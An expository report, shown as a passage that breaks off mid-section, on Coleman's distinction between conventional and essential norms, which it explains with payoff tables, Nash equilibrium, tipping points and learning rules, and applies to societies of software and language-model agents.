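# Conventional and Essential Norms in Social Science and in Agent Societies

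## Norms, games and societies of agents

A norm is a rule of behavior that members of a group generally follow and expect one another to follow. Keeping to one side of the road and not dropping litter in the street are both norms. In most countries they are also laws. We can imagine both rules without police, fines, angry looks or any other penalty that people impose on offenders.

Without punishment, drivers would still mostly keep left where everyone else does, because driving on the right would risk a collision with oncoming traffic. Littering is different because someone who drops a wrapper saves a walk to the bin, and one wrapper hardly changes the street. But the litter affects everyone who uses the street, and it builds up if enough people do the same.

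The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that people often follow a norm even in complete anonymity, with almost no risk of discovery. But it also describes an experiment by Reuben and Riedl on contributions to a shared good, in which every group without a means of punishment drifted towards free-riding, or leaving the contributions to others. Where members could punish one another, many groups came to contribute as much as they could, and others settled on shares that members could regard as fair. Goodwill therefore has some effect, but in that experiment it did not sustain contributions without punishment.

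The sociologist James Coleman called rules like the driving rule conventional norms and rules like the litter rule essential norms. Computer scientists took an interest in this distinction because they face the imagined case in practice. Someone who sets up a system in which many programs interact has to decide which rules the programs will follow without enforcement and which need a penalty.

### What counts as a norm

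A habit that everyone shares need not be a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) notes that everybody eats and sleeps, but not by convention. People who brush their teeth each morning would do so whatever they expected their neighbours to do, whereas people drive on the right because they expect others to.

A norm can also exist when few people visibly follow it. The entry on social norms cites a study of the Ik, a hunter-gatherer people, during a famine. They hunted alone and deliberately avoided receiving gifts so that no one could expect them to share or give in return. An observer would have seen very little sharing, but these evasions make sense only if a norm of sharing was still in force. Such cases are hard to reconcile with any definition that requires general compliance, and they are a reason to give expectations at least as much weight as conduct.

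A norm can also exist without people having agreed to it at any particular moment. The entry on convention quotes Bertrand Russell making this point about language, when he remarks that one can hardly picture a parliament of speechless elders voting to call a cow a cow.

Whether punishment belongs in the definition is more contentious. *Of Social Norms and Sanctioning*, by Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir, collects definitions from several fields, some of which include punishment and some of which do not. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart required only a guide to conduct that members of a society generally follow. The political scientist Robert Axelrod required that people usually act in a certain way and that others often punish them when they do not, which makes the existence of a norm a matter of degree. Villatoro and colleagues sided with Axelrod on punishment. They define a social norm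 as a restriction on agents' actions that members share and believe others share, and that followers enforce through sanctions (penalties or rewards for breaking or following the rule). Building sanctions into the definition prejudges which norms need them, a problem that Hart's wider definition avoids. The paper also describes norms that arise without any threat of punishment, and these would not meet its own definition under a strict reading.

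### Reading a payoff table

Game theory makes the contrast between the two rules precise. A game consists of players, the actions available to each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants the outcome. It should reflect everything the player cares about, so someone who would feel ashamed of littering has different payoffs from someone who would not.

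With two players, a table can hold all of this. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook, use the case of two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Each must pick a side without knowing what the other will pick:

| | Second driver: left | Second driver: right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver: left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First driver: right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

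The first driver chooses a row and the second chooses a column. In the cell where the two meet, the first number is the first driver's payoff and the second number is the second driver's. If both go left, each gets 1. If one goes left and the other right, each gets 0. (Left means each driver's own left, so drivers who make the same choice pass safely.) This is a coordination game, meaning a game with several equilibria (defined below) in which the players do best by matching their choices. The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention on the same game. *Convention for One* (2026) explains that its solutions count as arbitrary because there is always more than one, so a group could have settled on a different one.

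The litter rule calls for a different table. Suppose two neighbours share a yard, and each can either carry rubbish to the bin, which counts as cooperating, or drop it. The payoffs below are those that Villatoro and colleagues use for the prisoner's dilemma, a game that takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms:

| | Second neighbour: cooperate | Second neighbour: do not cooperate |
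|---|---|---|
| First neighbour: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First neighbour: do not cooperate | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second neighbour cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by dropping the rubbish. If the second drops the rubbish, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by dropping it too. Dropping is better in both cases, so the first neighbour doesn't need to guess what the second will do. The second neighbour can reason the same way. Both then end up with 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both cooperated.

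Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that any payoffs with *c* > *a* > *d* > *b* give a prisoner's dilemma, where *a* is the payoff when both players cooperate, *d* is the payoff when neither does, *c* is what a lone defector gets and *b* is what the defector's partner gets. Here *c*, *a*, *d* and *b* are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In their textbook's example, two people share a network, and each can run software that slows down when traffic is heavy or software that does not. If both run the software that slows down, their data arrives with a delay of 1 millisecond. If neither does, the delay is 3 milliseconds. If only one does, that user waits 4 milliseconds and the other does not wait. The payoffs are in the same order as in the littering case, so each user has the same temptation to defect.

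### Equilibrium and self-enforcing rules

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no single player gains by departing alone. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. In symbols, write *s* for a combination of choices, *s*ᵢ for player *i*'s part in it and *s*₋ᵢ for everyone else's. Then *s* is an equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative *t* open to that player,

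*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*, *s*₋ᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff. To test a cell of a table, hold one player's choice fixed, see whether the other could do better by switching, and then swap the roles.

In the drivers' table, left-left and right-right both pass the test, because a driver who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each driver in effect tosses a coin. Their choices then match half the time, so each can expect a payoff of ½. Neither can improve on that alone, because both sides are equally good against a coin-tosser. This is a fair picture of a road with no rule, so adding a rule doubles each driver's expected payoff from ½ to 1.

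In the neighbours' table, only the cell where each gets 1 passes. The cell where each gets 3 fails, because either neighbour can get 5 instead by dropping rubbish while the other keeps the yard clean.

A rule is self-enforcing if, even without sanctions, no one gains by breaking it while the others follow it. "Keep left" in the first table is self-enforcing, but "Carry your rubbish to the bin" in the second is not, since each neighbour gains 2 by breaking it. The economist Peyton Young included this idea in his definition of a convention, which Villatoro and colleagues adopt: all members keep to the pattern, all expect the others to keep to it, and each wants to keep to it as long as the others do. A litter rule in a tidy town could meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third.

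A self-enforcing norm can still be a bad one. In the second table, a custom of dropping rubbish everywhere would be self-enforcing, and everyone would be worse off for it. The same can happen, less dramatically, in coordination games. Macmillan's *Nash Equilibrium*, an appendix to an economics textbook, gives a version of the driving game in which both drivers get 5 on the right and only 2 on the left, on the grounds that more countries drive on the right and more cars suit it. Left-left is still an equilibrium, because a driver who switches alone meets oncoming traffic. Sweden was in roughly this position until 3 September 1967, when the whole country switched to the right at once.

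The prisoner's dilemma table describes a single meeting. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that even perfectly rational players may cooperate if they expect to meet repeatedly, with no known last meeting. Talking beforehand does not help in a single meeting, because a promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs.

### Societies of agents

In computer science, an agent is loosely a program or robot that acts on its own initiative, usually on somebody's behalf. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give no strict definition because the competing ones contradict one another. Instead, they describe multiagent systems as those with several autonomous entities whose information or interests diverge. One of their examples is a shopping agent that watches online sellers for its owner and must take the agents of rival buyers into account. An agent society is a set of such programs, with different goals or owners,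 that share an environment. Some writers use a stricter definition. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), agents scattered across the open internet with no common rules or means of settling disputes do not yet form a society. Under the looser definition they do, and we can then ask whether such a society could acquire common rules.

In an early and influential proposal, *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) suggested that the designer of a system of agents lay down "social laws" before the system runs. They had in mind a plan at Stanford University to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each with a different programmer. One person could not sensibly program all the robots, and having them negotiate every time two paths crossed would swamp the system. A social law could instead require every robot to keep to the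 right of its path.

On a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, one of their laws makes every robot move constantly along a single snaking route through all the squares. No two robots ever collide, and each reaches any destination in a number of steps that grows with *n*², but a robot may have to tour the entire grid to reach the square next door. A second law, for robots that can detect others close by, lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first and lets robots plan routes close to the best available. Both guarantees hold only if all the programmers obey the laws.

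It is safe to assume that agents will obey a law to keep right, since no programmer gains from a head-on collision, but the assumption does not hold for every law. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, observed that when each agent has a different designer, obeying some laws may be irrational. He therefore looked for stable laws, which an agent has no reason to break as long as the other agent obeys them. Stable laws resemble self-enforcing rules, but his agents are more cautious than the usual players in game theory, because each one picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He proved that some encounters have no stable law.

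Villatoro and colleagues report two views of how norms work in systems of agents, both taken from *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008). On the "legalistic" view, an authority imposes norms from the top down to regulate the system, and agents often comply because of sanctions rather than because they share the norm. On the "interactionist" view, norms emerge from the bottom up, without a designer, as regularities in agents' dealings with one another. Agents conform because their goals coincide, because they feel part of the group or because they share its values. Formal penalties may be unnecessary, since blame and exclusion are often enough.

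An authority that imposes a norm can either make violations impossible by construction or leave them possible and then detect and sanction them, as *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) explains. The first option has limits when the norm concerns the state of the physical world. The software that runs a building can refuse a forbidden command, but that does not guarantee that the building stays in the required state.

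Whether a rule is self-enforcing does not depend on who makes it. A government can decree which side of the road to drive on, or drivers can settle into a habit, and either way the rule is self-enforcing once established. Norms that emerge are not always benign. Boella and colleagues mention an online community, the Digital City, where norms developed among the established users and newcomers were treated as outsiders.

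For a long time researchers studied these questions mostly in theory and simulation. By 2026 companies and individuals were using agents built on language models to act for them on shared platforms. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, give the examples of marketing agents that compete for attention on social media, and of MoltBook, a network where people's personal agents post and deal with one another. Norms of a sort have already appeared on MoltBook. *MoltNet* (2026) found recurring styles of post in most of its communities, and found agents that objected in words when others broke the pattern.

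No single designer writes all these agents, so nobody can assume they will obey, and they need both conventional and essential norms. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes norms about which agent may speak next and on what subject. If no agent cares much about its place in the queue, such a rule resembles the convention of driving on the left. A ban on misleading posts is more like the essential norm against littering, because an agent that breaks it while its competitors comply may win the audience they are all competing for.

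## How conventional and essential norms are defined

In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), Coleman tried to explain how whole societies behave from the choices of the individuals in them. Many sociologists began with norms and used them to explain what individuals do, which Coleman complained left a person as merely "a socialized element of a social system". Some theorists of rational choice, who explain conduct by people's pursuit of their own interests, left norms out altogether. According to Tajima (田島, 2016), in *コールマン社会規範論における「行為の外部性」、「関連した他者」及び「社会的関係」*, a Japanese study of the theory, Coleman was satisfied with neither approach. He thought norms exist and affect what people do, but he wanted to explain how they arise among people who each pursue their own interests.

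According to Coleman's tenth chapter, "The Demand for Effective Norms", norms specify which actions a set of people regard as proper or improper. A norm about an action exists when the group agrees that other people, rather than the person who performs the action, have the right to control it. In a train compartment with no norm about smoking, the smoker decides whether to light up, and the other passengers can only ask the smoker not to. Under a norm against smoking, the other passengers have a say in the decision. Opp (2018), in *Externalities, Social Networks and the Emergence of Norms*, takes this right of control to mean a consensus that those other people may apply sanctions.

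This definition suits smoking and littering better than driving. A driver who keeps left to avoid a crash would do so even if no one else had a right to object.

### Why people want a norm

Other people want a say in an action because it affects them. An externality is a cost or benefit that an action brings to someone other than the actor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Coleman's view that the actor has no reason to consider this effect because no direct compensation reflects it. For example, firms that pollute a river pay nothing to the people who fish there, who want less pollution. A householder who clears snow from the pavement likewise gets nothing from the passers-by, who want more of it cleared.

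In Coleman's theory, an externality creates a demand for a norm only if the action affects a number of people in similar ways and they cannot deal with it by buying control of the action. Opp illustrates these conditions with smoking. If smoke bothers only one person, there may be no joint interest in a rule. A non-smoker could pay the smoker to stop, but people frown on such offers. If such payments became common, anyone could earn money by lighting a cigarette and charging the neighbours for putting it out.

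Coleman thought that an exchange could often replace a norm when only two people are involved. Tajima reports that Coleman applied this even to the prisoner's dilemma, where the two players exchange control of their actions. If the two neighbours who share a yard did this, the first would decide whether the second carries rubbish to the bin. The first gains if the second does so, getting 3 rather than 0 if the first also carries rubbish and 5 rather than 1 if not, so the first decides that the second will. The second decides the same for the first, and both get 3.

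A swap of this kind goes further than a promise, because someone who makes a promise still controls the decision. But it works only if neither neighbour can take the decision back, and Coleman assumed that the transfer is binding. Even if transfers were binding, a swap would be far too complicated on a street with hundreds of residents and passers-by, and Coleman expected a demand for norms in such cases.

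People can want a norm for years without getting one, because someone also has to apply the sanctions. Coleman made this a separate condition, and thought that people were more likely to meet it if those harmed by the action have social ties with one another.

Opp objects to the account of demand because small externalities often produce no demand for a norm. Passengers put up with ringing phones and crying children, and there are even norms that require people to put up with crying children. Opp therefore suggests that an externality has to pass some threshold before people want a norm.

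The other problem is that some norms seem to arise without any externality to regulate. Opp's examples include table manners that lower classes copied from higher ones, fashions that firms created to make money, and special words that groups adopt to be different. (His example of politely taking the smaller piece of pie is less convincing, since whoever takes the larger piece leaves less for the others.) *How to integrate theories of norm emergence* (Opp 2026) adds norms that signal distinctiveness and commitment to a group, with the Hells Angels motorcycle club as the example. Coleman's theory is best read as saying that people will want a norm about an action if it has externalities of the right kind, which does not imply that every norm began this way.

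### Targets, beneficiaries and focal actions

In Coleman's terms, a norm's targets are the people whose actions it governs, and its beneficiaries are the people who gain when the targets follow it. Beneficiaries are the ones with a reason to uphold the norm and sanction those who break it. In "Children should be seen and not heard", an example Villatoro and colleagues take from Coleman, the targets are children and the beneficiaries are adults who want quiet.

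A norm is disjoint if no one is both target and beneficiary, as in the case of the children and adults. It is conjoint if the targets and beneficiaries are the same individuals. The norm against littering in a shared street is roughly conjoint, since everyone who uses the street has to refrain from littering and enjoys the result. A norm against smoking indoors falls between the two, since a smoker who dislikes other people's smoke is both a target and a beneficiary, but a non-smoker is only a beneficiary.

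The difference matters when we ask whether a norm is a good thing. Suppose ten people live on a street, and dropping a piece of litter saves the person who drops it 2 units of trouble but causes each of the other nine 1 unit. If all ten drop a piece, each saves 2 units and bears 9, for a net loss of 7, whereas if no one does, no one gains or loses. A norm against littering that everyone follows therefore leaves each person 7 units better off than if everyone littered, even though anyone could still gain 2 by breaking it alone.

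Suppose one smoker shares a room with three non-smokers. The smoker gains 2 from smoking, and each non-smoker loses 1. With a norm against smoking, the non-smokers gain 3 in total and the smoker loses 2. We might call that an improvement, if it makes sense to add up different people's gains and losses, but the smoker is still worse off. If smoking were worth 4 to the smoker, the norm's total losses would exceed its total gains, yet the non-smokers would want it just as much.

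Tajima points out an asymmetry between conjoint and disjoint norms in Coleman's theory. In a group of similar people, a conjoint norm makes everyone better off or everyone worse off, so there is little room for argument about whether it is efficient. A disjoint norm makes its beneficiaries better off and its targets worse off.

Coleman also distinguished proscriptive norms, which discourage an action ("Do not smoke here"), from prescriptive norms, which encourage one ("Clear the snow from your pavement"). This distinction has little to do with whether a norm is conventional or essential. When there are only two options, the same rule can take either form, since "Keep left" and "Do not drive on the right" require the same thing of a driver.

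Coleman called the action that a norm encourages or discourages its focal action. Villatoro and colleagues write that he borrowed this term directly from game theory, where a focal point is a solution that players who cannot communicate tend to choose because it seems natural or special. They imagine a couple on a first visit to Paris who have to meet but have not agreed on a place. Each might go to the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre pyramid or the Arc de Triomphe, because the other is likely to think of it too.

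The similarity of the terms "focal action" and "focal point" is probably a coincidence. Opp quotes Coleman's definition of a sanction as something a beneficiary does that has an effect in "moving the focal action in the direction intended by the sanctioner". In a sentence that Villatoro and colleagues themselves quote, Coleman describes proscriptive norms as "damping out the focal actions". Both passages make sense if the focal action is simply the action that the norm is about. For a norm against smoking, the focal action is then smoking, and sanctions reduce it. If the focal action were a focal point, the norm would suppress the solution on which people were converging.

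The mix-up does little harm for driving, where drivers might well settle on one side because it stood out. It is more misleading in the prisoner's dilemma, where Villatoro and colleagues call mutual cooperation a focal point. Focal points matter in game theory mainly because they help players choose among several equilibria, and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once.

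### The two classes and the restatement of 2010

Coleman drew the distinction between conventional and essential norms in a short section on the varieties of norms. As Tajima summarizes it, convention supplies the content of a conventional norm, while the content of an essential norm rests on something more than convention. The action a conventional norm favours is arbitrary, but the action an essential norm favours is not, because the interests of its targets and beneficiaries conflict. In a passage that Villatoro and colleagues quote, Coleman writes that the targets' interests lie "in the direction of action opposing observance of the norm", whereas the beneficiaries want people to observe it.

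In 2010 Villatoro and colleagues restated the distinction for researchers who work on systems of agents. They define conventional norms as those that solve coordination problems, such as how to greet people, where individual and collective interests do not conflict and what matters is that everyone does the same thing. Essential norms solve or ease collective action problems, such as recycling, where all would gain if enough members contributed but individuals may be better off not contributing.

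This restatement differs from Coleman's account in two ways. Villatoro and colleagues describe conventional norms as ones that "naturally emerge, with no threat of punishment". This defines them partly by their origin, which fits badly with Sweden's change to driving on the right, a convention that the government planned. *Self-Organization in Decentralized Agent Societies through Social Norms* (Villatoro, 2011) gives a better definition that leaves origins out. It defines a conventional norm as one of several possible norms that would work equally well if the whole population adopted the same one. Its examples are communication protocols, greetings and which side of the road to drive on.

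The more important difference is that the 2010 version leaves out many disjoint essential norms, though it fits conjoint ones such as the norm against littering. For example, the rule that children should be seen and not heard meets Coleman's description of an essential norm, because children who would rather make noise have an interest in breaking it and adults have an interest in its observance. But the rule does not solve a collective action problem among the children, who gain nothing from being silent together.

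The narrower definition makes little difference in a simulation where all agents are alike, but it could matter a lot in a market where some agents sell and others buy. For example, a rule that forbids sellers' agents from charging more to buyers in a hurry would bind sellers for the benefit of buyers. This rule is essential by Coleman's description, but a designer who looked only for collective action problems might miss it.

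The restatement was still useful because the two classes lead to different research questions. For conventional norms, Villatoro studied how to dissolve "subconventions", which arise when part of a network settles on a different convention from the majority. For essential norms, he studied punishment and how agents come to follow norms for their own sake. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) still credits the 2010 paper with the two classes and places its own work under essential norms.

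Other writers make nearly the same distinction in different words. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (2010) separates coordination norms, which are self-enforcing, from cooperation norms, which are not self-enforcing, because individuals have an incentive to deviate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) uses the word "conventions" in games of common interest and reserves "norms" for patterns that social rewards and sanctions reinforce in games of mixed motives. Under that usage, driving on the left is a convention and not a norm, while this report calls it a conventional norm.

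### Two tests

The definitions above combine two questions that we can ask separately:

- **Arbitrariness:** would another rule have served the beneficiaries as well?
- **Temptation:** would a target gain by breaking the rule while the others keep it?

A norm is clearly conventional if another rule would have worked as well and no target would gain by breaking the norm. It is clearly essential if no other rule would have worked as well and at least some targets would gain by breaking it.

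Both questions have a simple form in the notation for equilibrium. Let *s* be the combination of choices in which everyone follows the rule. There is temptation if, for some target *i* and some alternative *t* open to that target,

*u*ᵢ(*t*, *s*₋ᵢ) > *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ).

This is the negation of the equilibrium condition, so a rule without temptation is self-enforcing. The rule is arbitrary if there is another rule for which *u*ⱼ(*s*′) = *u*ⱼ(*s*) for every beneficiary *j*, where *s*′ is the combination in which everyone follows that other rule. In the drivers' table from the previous section, both sides of the road give each driver 1, so the rule is arbitrary. In the neighbours' table, carrying rubbish to the bin gives each neighbour 3 and dropping it gives each 1, so the rule is not arbitrary.

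Here are the answers for four familiar norms:

| Norm | Would another rule have served as well? | Would a target gain by breaking it alone? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on the left | Yes, driving on the right | No, because of the risk of a crash | Conventional |
| Greet people with a handshake | Yes, a bow or a kiss on the cheek | No, the greeting would misfire | Conventional |
| Do not drop litter | No | Yes, by saving a walk to the bin | Essential |
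| Do not smoke near non-smokers | No | Yes, by enjoying a cigarette | Essential |

Posner and Rasmusen's *Creating and Enforcing Norms* calls the convention of driving on the right the classic example of a self-enforcing norm. They list it under "automatic sanctions", and so count the consequences of breaking the rule, such as a crash, as a kind of sanction. Coleman uses "sanction" for something that a norm's beneficiary does to influence its target, so in his usage a crash is a bad outcome but not a sanction.

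Whether a norm is conventional or essential can depend on exactly how the rule is stated. If everyone shakes hands, someone who tries to kiss people instead gains nothing and makes the greeting awkward, so there is no temptation to break the rule "Greet your neighbours with a handshake". There could be some temptation to break the broader rule "Greet your neighbours", because a person in a hurry might gain by walking straight past. Similarly, it is arbitrary that a country drives on the left, but not that its drivers all keep to the same side.

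Some details of how a town handles litter are arbitrary, such as which corner the bins stand on or whether the bins for glass are green or blue, but these are further rules about where rubbish should go. A rule that allowed everyone to drop it in the street would not serve the residents as well, and a person carrying a wrapper would still like to be rid of it.

The arbitrariness test refers to beneficiaries because of cases like smoking. A smoker may think that a rule allowing cigarettes everywhere would serve perfectly well, but it would not serve the non-smokers, whose interest gives rise to the norm. In a conjoint case such as littering, the answer is the same whoever we ask, as long as they are comparing two rules that everyone would follow.

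The temptation test can misclassify a norm when payoffs include feelings such as shame. Suppose the norm against littering has worked so well that everyone on the street would feel terrible about dropping a wrapper. If we include that feeling, no one gains by littering, and the norm looks conventional. Villatoro calls this process internalization, in which agents come to follow a norm as an end in itself, without needing an outside reward or penalty.

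We should apply the test to the interests people would have without the norm's sanctions and without the guilt they have learned to feel about breaking it. Otherwise, we would classify every successful norm as conventional. This is close to what Coleman meant by the targets' interests, since he was trying to explain where norms and sanctions come from. It can be difficult to know what people would want if they had never learned a norm. It is easier to identify these interests for a simple program whose designer wrote down its payoffs.

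The two tests can disagree. In the version of the driving game where right-right has a payoff of 5 and left-left has a payoff of 2, no one is tempted to break a rule of driving on the right, but driving on the left would not have served as well. If a conventional norm must have an equally good alternative, this rule is not conventional. Most people would still want to call it a convention, since drivers could have settled on the left and kept to it.

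### What the "underlying need" is

Both conventional and essential norms can meet underlying needs, but only for essential norms does the need determine what the rule should be. Drivers badly need to avoid head-on collisions, so there should be some rule about which side of the road to drive on, but that need doesn't determine which side. With littering, the need also determines the content of the rule. It is therefore only roughly right to say that essential norms track underlying needs and conventional norms do not.

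We can see why from the two payoff tables. When the first driver switches from left to right, the second driver's payoff falls by 1 if the second is on the left and rises by 1 if the second is on the right. Whether driving on the right is harmful depends entirely on which side other people drive on, so no one has a reason to want a norm against it in particular until a custom exists.

Dropping rubbish, by contrast, harms the other neighbour whatever that neighbour does. If the second neighbour carries rubbish to the bin, the first neighbour's dropping it lowers the second's payoff from 3 to 0. If the second neighbour also drops rubbish, it lowers the second's payoff from 5 to 1. The second neighbour would like the first to stop in both cases, so the externality always has the same sign, and this determines which behaviour the norm requires.

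The need that an essential norm tracks is the beneficiaries' interest in limiting an externality, or in encouraging one if the action helps them. It need not be an interest of the targets, as the smoker's case shows, or of the group as a whole. An essential norm can therefore be a bad one, although the word "need" suggests otherwise. The adults' wish for quiet is enough to give "Children should be seen and not heard" its direction, even if the rule harms the children more than it benefits the adults.

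The word "track" can also mislead by suggesting that norms appear when people need them and disappear when they do not. Coleman explains only why people demand a norm. That demand may go unmet because no one enforces the norm, and a norm might outlast the interest that first created it.

### Three similar distinctions

Several other classifications resemble Coleman's without matching it exactly. The closest is in the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), which describes three kinds of situation that give rise to norms. Coordination norms help people who want to match their choices. Prisoner's-dilemma norms keep people from defecting when everyone would be better off if no one did. Norms of partiality protect an unequal arrangement, such as the distribution of property, in the interest of those it favours.

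Coordination norms match conventional norms fairly well, and prisoner's-dilemma norms match conjoint essential norms. Coleman's scheme has no separate class for norms of partiality, and the nearest equivalent is a disjoint essential norm. For example, a rule against taking other people's property benefits those who own a lot, while someone who owns nothing might gain by breaking it. But an unequal arrangement can also be self-enforcing, if a custom favours one side and the other side would lose even more by departing from it alone. Ullmann-Margalit made inequality part of her classification, whereas Coleman dealt with it mostly by asking who the targets and beneficiaries are.

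In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defined conventions and social norms in terms of people's beliefs and preferences. On her account, people follow a convention because they expect enough others to follow it and, given that expectation, want to follow it too. They prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they expect enough others to follow it and also believe that enough others think they ought to, perhaps with sanctions for those who do not. She called beliefs about what others do empirical expectations, and beliefs about what others think one should do normative expectations.

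Bicchieri's definitions often classify norms the same way as Coleman's division. Driving on the left is a convention for Bicchieri, and a rule against littering is typically a social norm. But someone who would never drop litter, whatever the neighbours did or thought, has an unconditional preference and so is not following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. If everyone on the street were like that, there would be no social norm against littering there, only a shared personal or moral rule. By Coleman's description, the rule could still be an essential norm, because dropping litter would still save the litterer a walk and spoil the street for others.

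The two approaches also require different evidence. Applying Bicchieri's definitions requires finding out what people expect of one another and whether their preferences would change if those expectations did. Applying the two tests requires knowing who gains and who loses from an action. Her account is better suited to explaining why a given person complies. The tests are more useful for considering a rule that no one follows yet, because there are no expectations about it to measure.

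Developmental psychologists use the word "conventional" in another sense. *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (Göckeritz et al., 2014) describes Jean Piaget's view that children regard rules as sacred and unchangeable until they are about ten. Later work suggested that much younger children are more discerning. In the 1970s, Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel watched preschool children and found that they reacted quite differently to breaches that involved harm than to merely conventional ones. In 1983, Turiel reported that children of three and four already understand moral and conventional norms differently.

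In this research tradition, a moral breach is wrong because of what it does to someone, and would remain wrong even if a teacher allowed it. A conventional breach is wrong only because a rule forbids it. This resembles Coleman's idea that a conventional norm could have been otherwise, but it is a different test. A school rule that children raise their hands before speaking is conventional in Turiel's sense, since the teacher could abolish it. Yet a child who calls out while the others wait gets heard first, so the rule looks essential by the temptation test.

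Driving on the wrong side of the road shows the opposite mismatch. It can kill people, so it is a serious wrong by any standard based on harm. But the rule it breaks is still a conventional norm in Coleman's sense, because the other side would have served as well and drivers have no reason to break the rule while everyone else keeps it.

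## How agents settle on a conventional norm

Driving on the left is self-enforcing once everyone does it, but this does not explain how a country came to drive on the left. A government can choose the side of the road by decree, as Sweden's did in 1967. But nobody decreed how people greet one another or what they call a cow, and programs can also develop a shared convention that no designer chose.

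### Three definitions of a convention

Lewis's definition concerns a situation that keeps recurring in some population. As Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, summarize it, a pattern of behaviour is a convention if it is common knowledge in the population that

- everyone conforms to the pattern,
- everyone expects everyone else to conform, and
- everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do.

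Common knowledge is a demanding condition because everyone has to know these things, know that everyone else knows them, and so on without end. Young's definition from the first section keeps the three listed conditions but drops common knowledge, so it is easier to apply to simple programs.

To be a norm, a pattern must also extend beyond a single pair of people. In the dictionary entry *Social Norms*, Young (2007) imagines two people who can share a dollar if they agree on how to divide it and get nothing otherwise. They might settle on 43 cents and 57 cents. This split is an equilibrium, because neither could gain by asking for more, but it is only a habit of those two people. An even split is a norm because it is customary and everyone knows it is.

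Shoham and Tennenholtz define a convention more formally. In a game, each agent has a set of available actions, and a social law narrows that set. A convention is a social law that narrows it to a single action. If drivers can go left, right or down the middle, "Do not drive in the middle" is a social law and "Keep left" is a convention. Of the two laws for robots on a grid, the snaking route is a convention because it leaves a robot only one move from each square. The law with one-way lanes is not a convention, because robots can still plan their own routes.

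This formal definition leaves out expectations and preferences. A law that makes two neighbours carry their rubbish to the bin also leaves each of them only one action, so the definition would count it as a convention even though it is an essential norm. The definition describes what a population does once it has settled on a norm, but not why it would stay settled, which Lewis's and Young's conditions explain.

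### The tipping point

Suppose an agent is about to meet a random member of a population in which a share *p* uses action A and everyone else uses B. Matching on A pays *a*, matching on B pays *b*, and a mismatch pays nothing. Choosing A then pays *pa* on average, and choosing B pays (1 − *p*)*b*. A is the better choice when

*pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, or equivalently *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

If the two actions have equal payoffs, the tipping point is one half, and each agent should choose the majority's action. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, A is better when more than a third of the others use it. In the version of the driving game with a payoff of 5 for the right and 2 for the left, the tipping point for driving on the right is 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

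Each agent that switches to A makes A a little more attractive to everyone else. A population just above the tipping point therefore tends to move towards A, and one just below it tends to move towards B. A convention can emerge this way without a designer. A few chance meetings give one action a small lead, which then grows because agents respond to it.

By the same arithmetic, a population can get stuck on the left even though the right would be better for everyone, because nobody wants to be among the first 29 per cent to switch.

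The formula above leaves out the harm from crashes. If each agent loses *c* in a mismatch, the tipping point becomes (*b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, a loss of 1 raises it from 33 to 40 per cent, and a loss of 10 raises it to 48 per cent. When mismatches are very harmful, it hardly matters which convention is better, and agents should do whatever most others do.

### Two learning rules

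Young's entry describes a learning rule in which agents know the *p* in the formula only for the previous period and do not always act on it. In each period, an agent chooses the best response to what the population did last time with probability *λ*(1 − *ε*). With probability *λε* it "trembles", picking an action at random. Otherwise it repeats its last action out of inertia.

Suppose 60 of 100 agents use A, the payoffs for A and B are equal, *λ* = ½ and *ε* = 1/10. A is the best response, so on average 45 agents choose it deliberately. Another 5 tremble, and half of those choose A. The remaining 50 repeat their previous choice, adding 30 users of A. The expected total is therefore 77.5. It rises to about 86 and 91 in the next two periods and levels off at 95 because some agents always tremble.

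Trembles can also overturn any convention. Very rarely, enough agents tremble at once to push the population past the tipping point, and it then moves quickly to the other convention. Young describes long periods of stability separated by rapid shifts.

Over a long time, these accidents favour conventions that are hard to dislodge, which need not be the best ones. Young's example is money that people can also wear. Suppose silver pays 6 as money, if the other person uses it too, and 1 as jewellery whatever the other person does. Shells pay 2 as money and 4 as jewellery. Everyone gets 7 if all use silver but only 6 if all use shells. If a share *p* uses silver, an agent gets 6*p* + 1 from silver and 2(1 − *p*) + 4 from shells, so silver is the better choice only when *p* is above 5/8. A silver-using population will therefore move to shells once slightly more than 3/8 of it has switched, but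 moving back requires more than 5/8 to switch. When trembles are rare, the population uses shells nearly all the time. Young notes that if the payoffs came only from matching, the same process would favour the money with the highest payoff.

Shoham and Tennenholtz studied a rule they called highest cumulative reward, which requires even less information because each agent has to know only its own payoffs. An agent remembers a fixed number of recent meetings and adds up the payoffs it got from each action in them. It switches if another action has a higher total than its current one.

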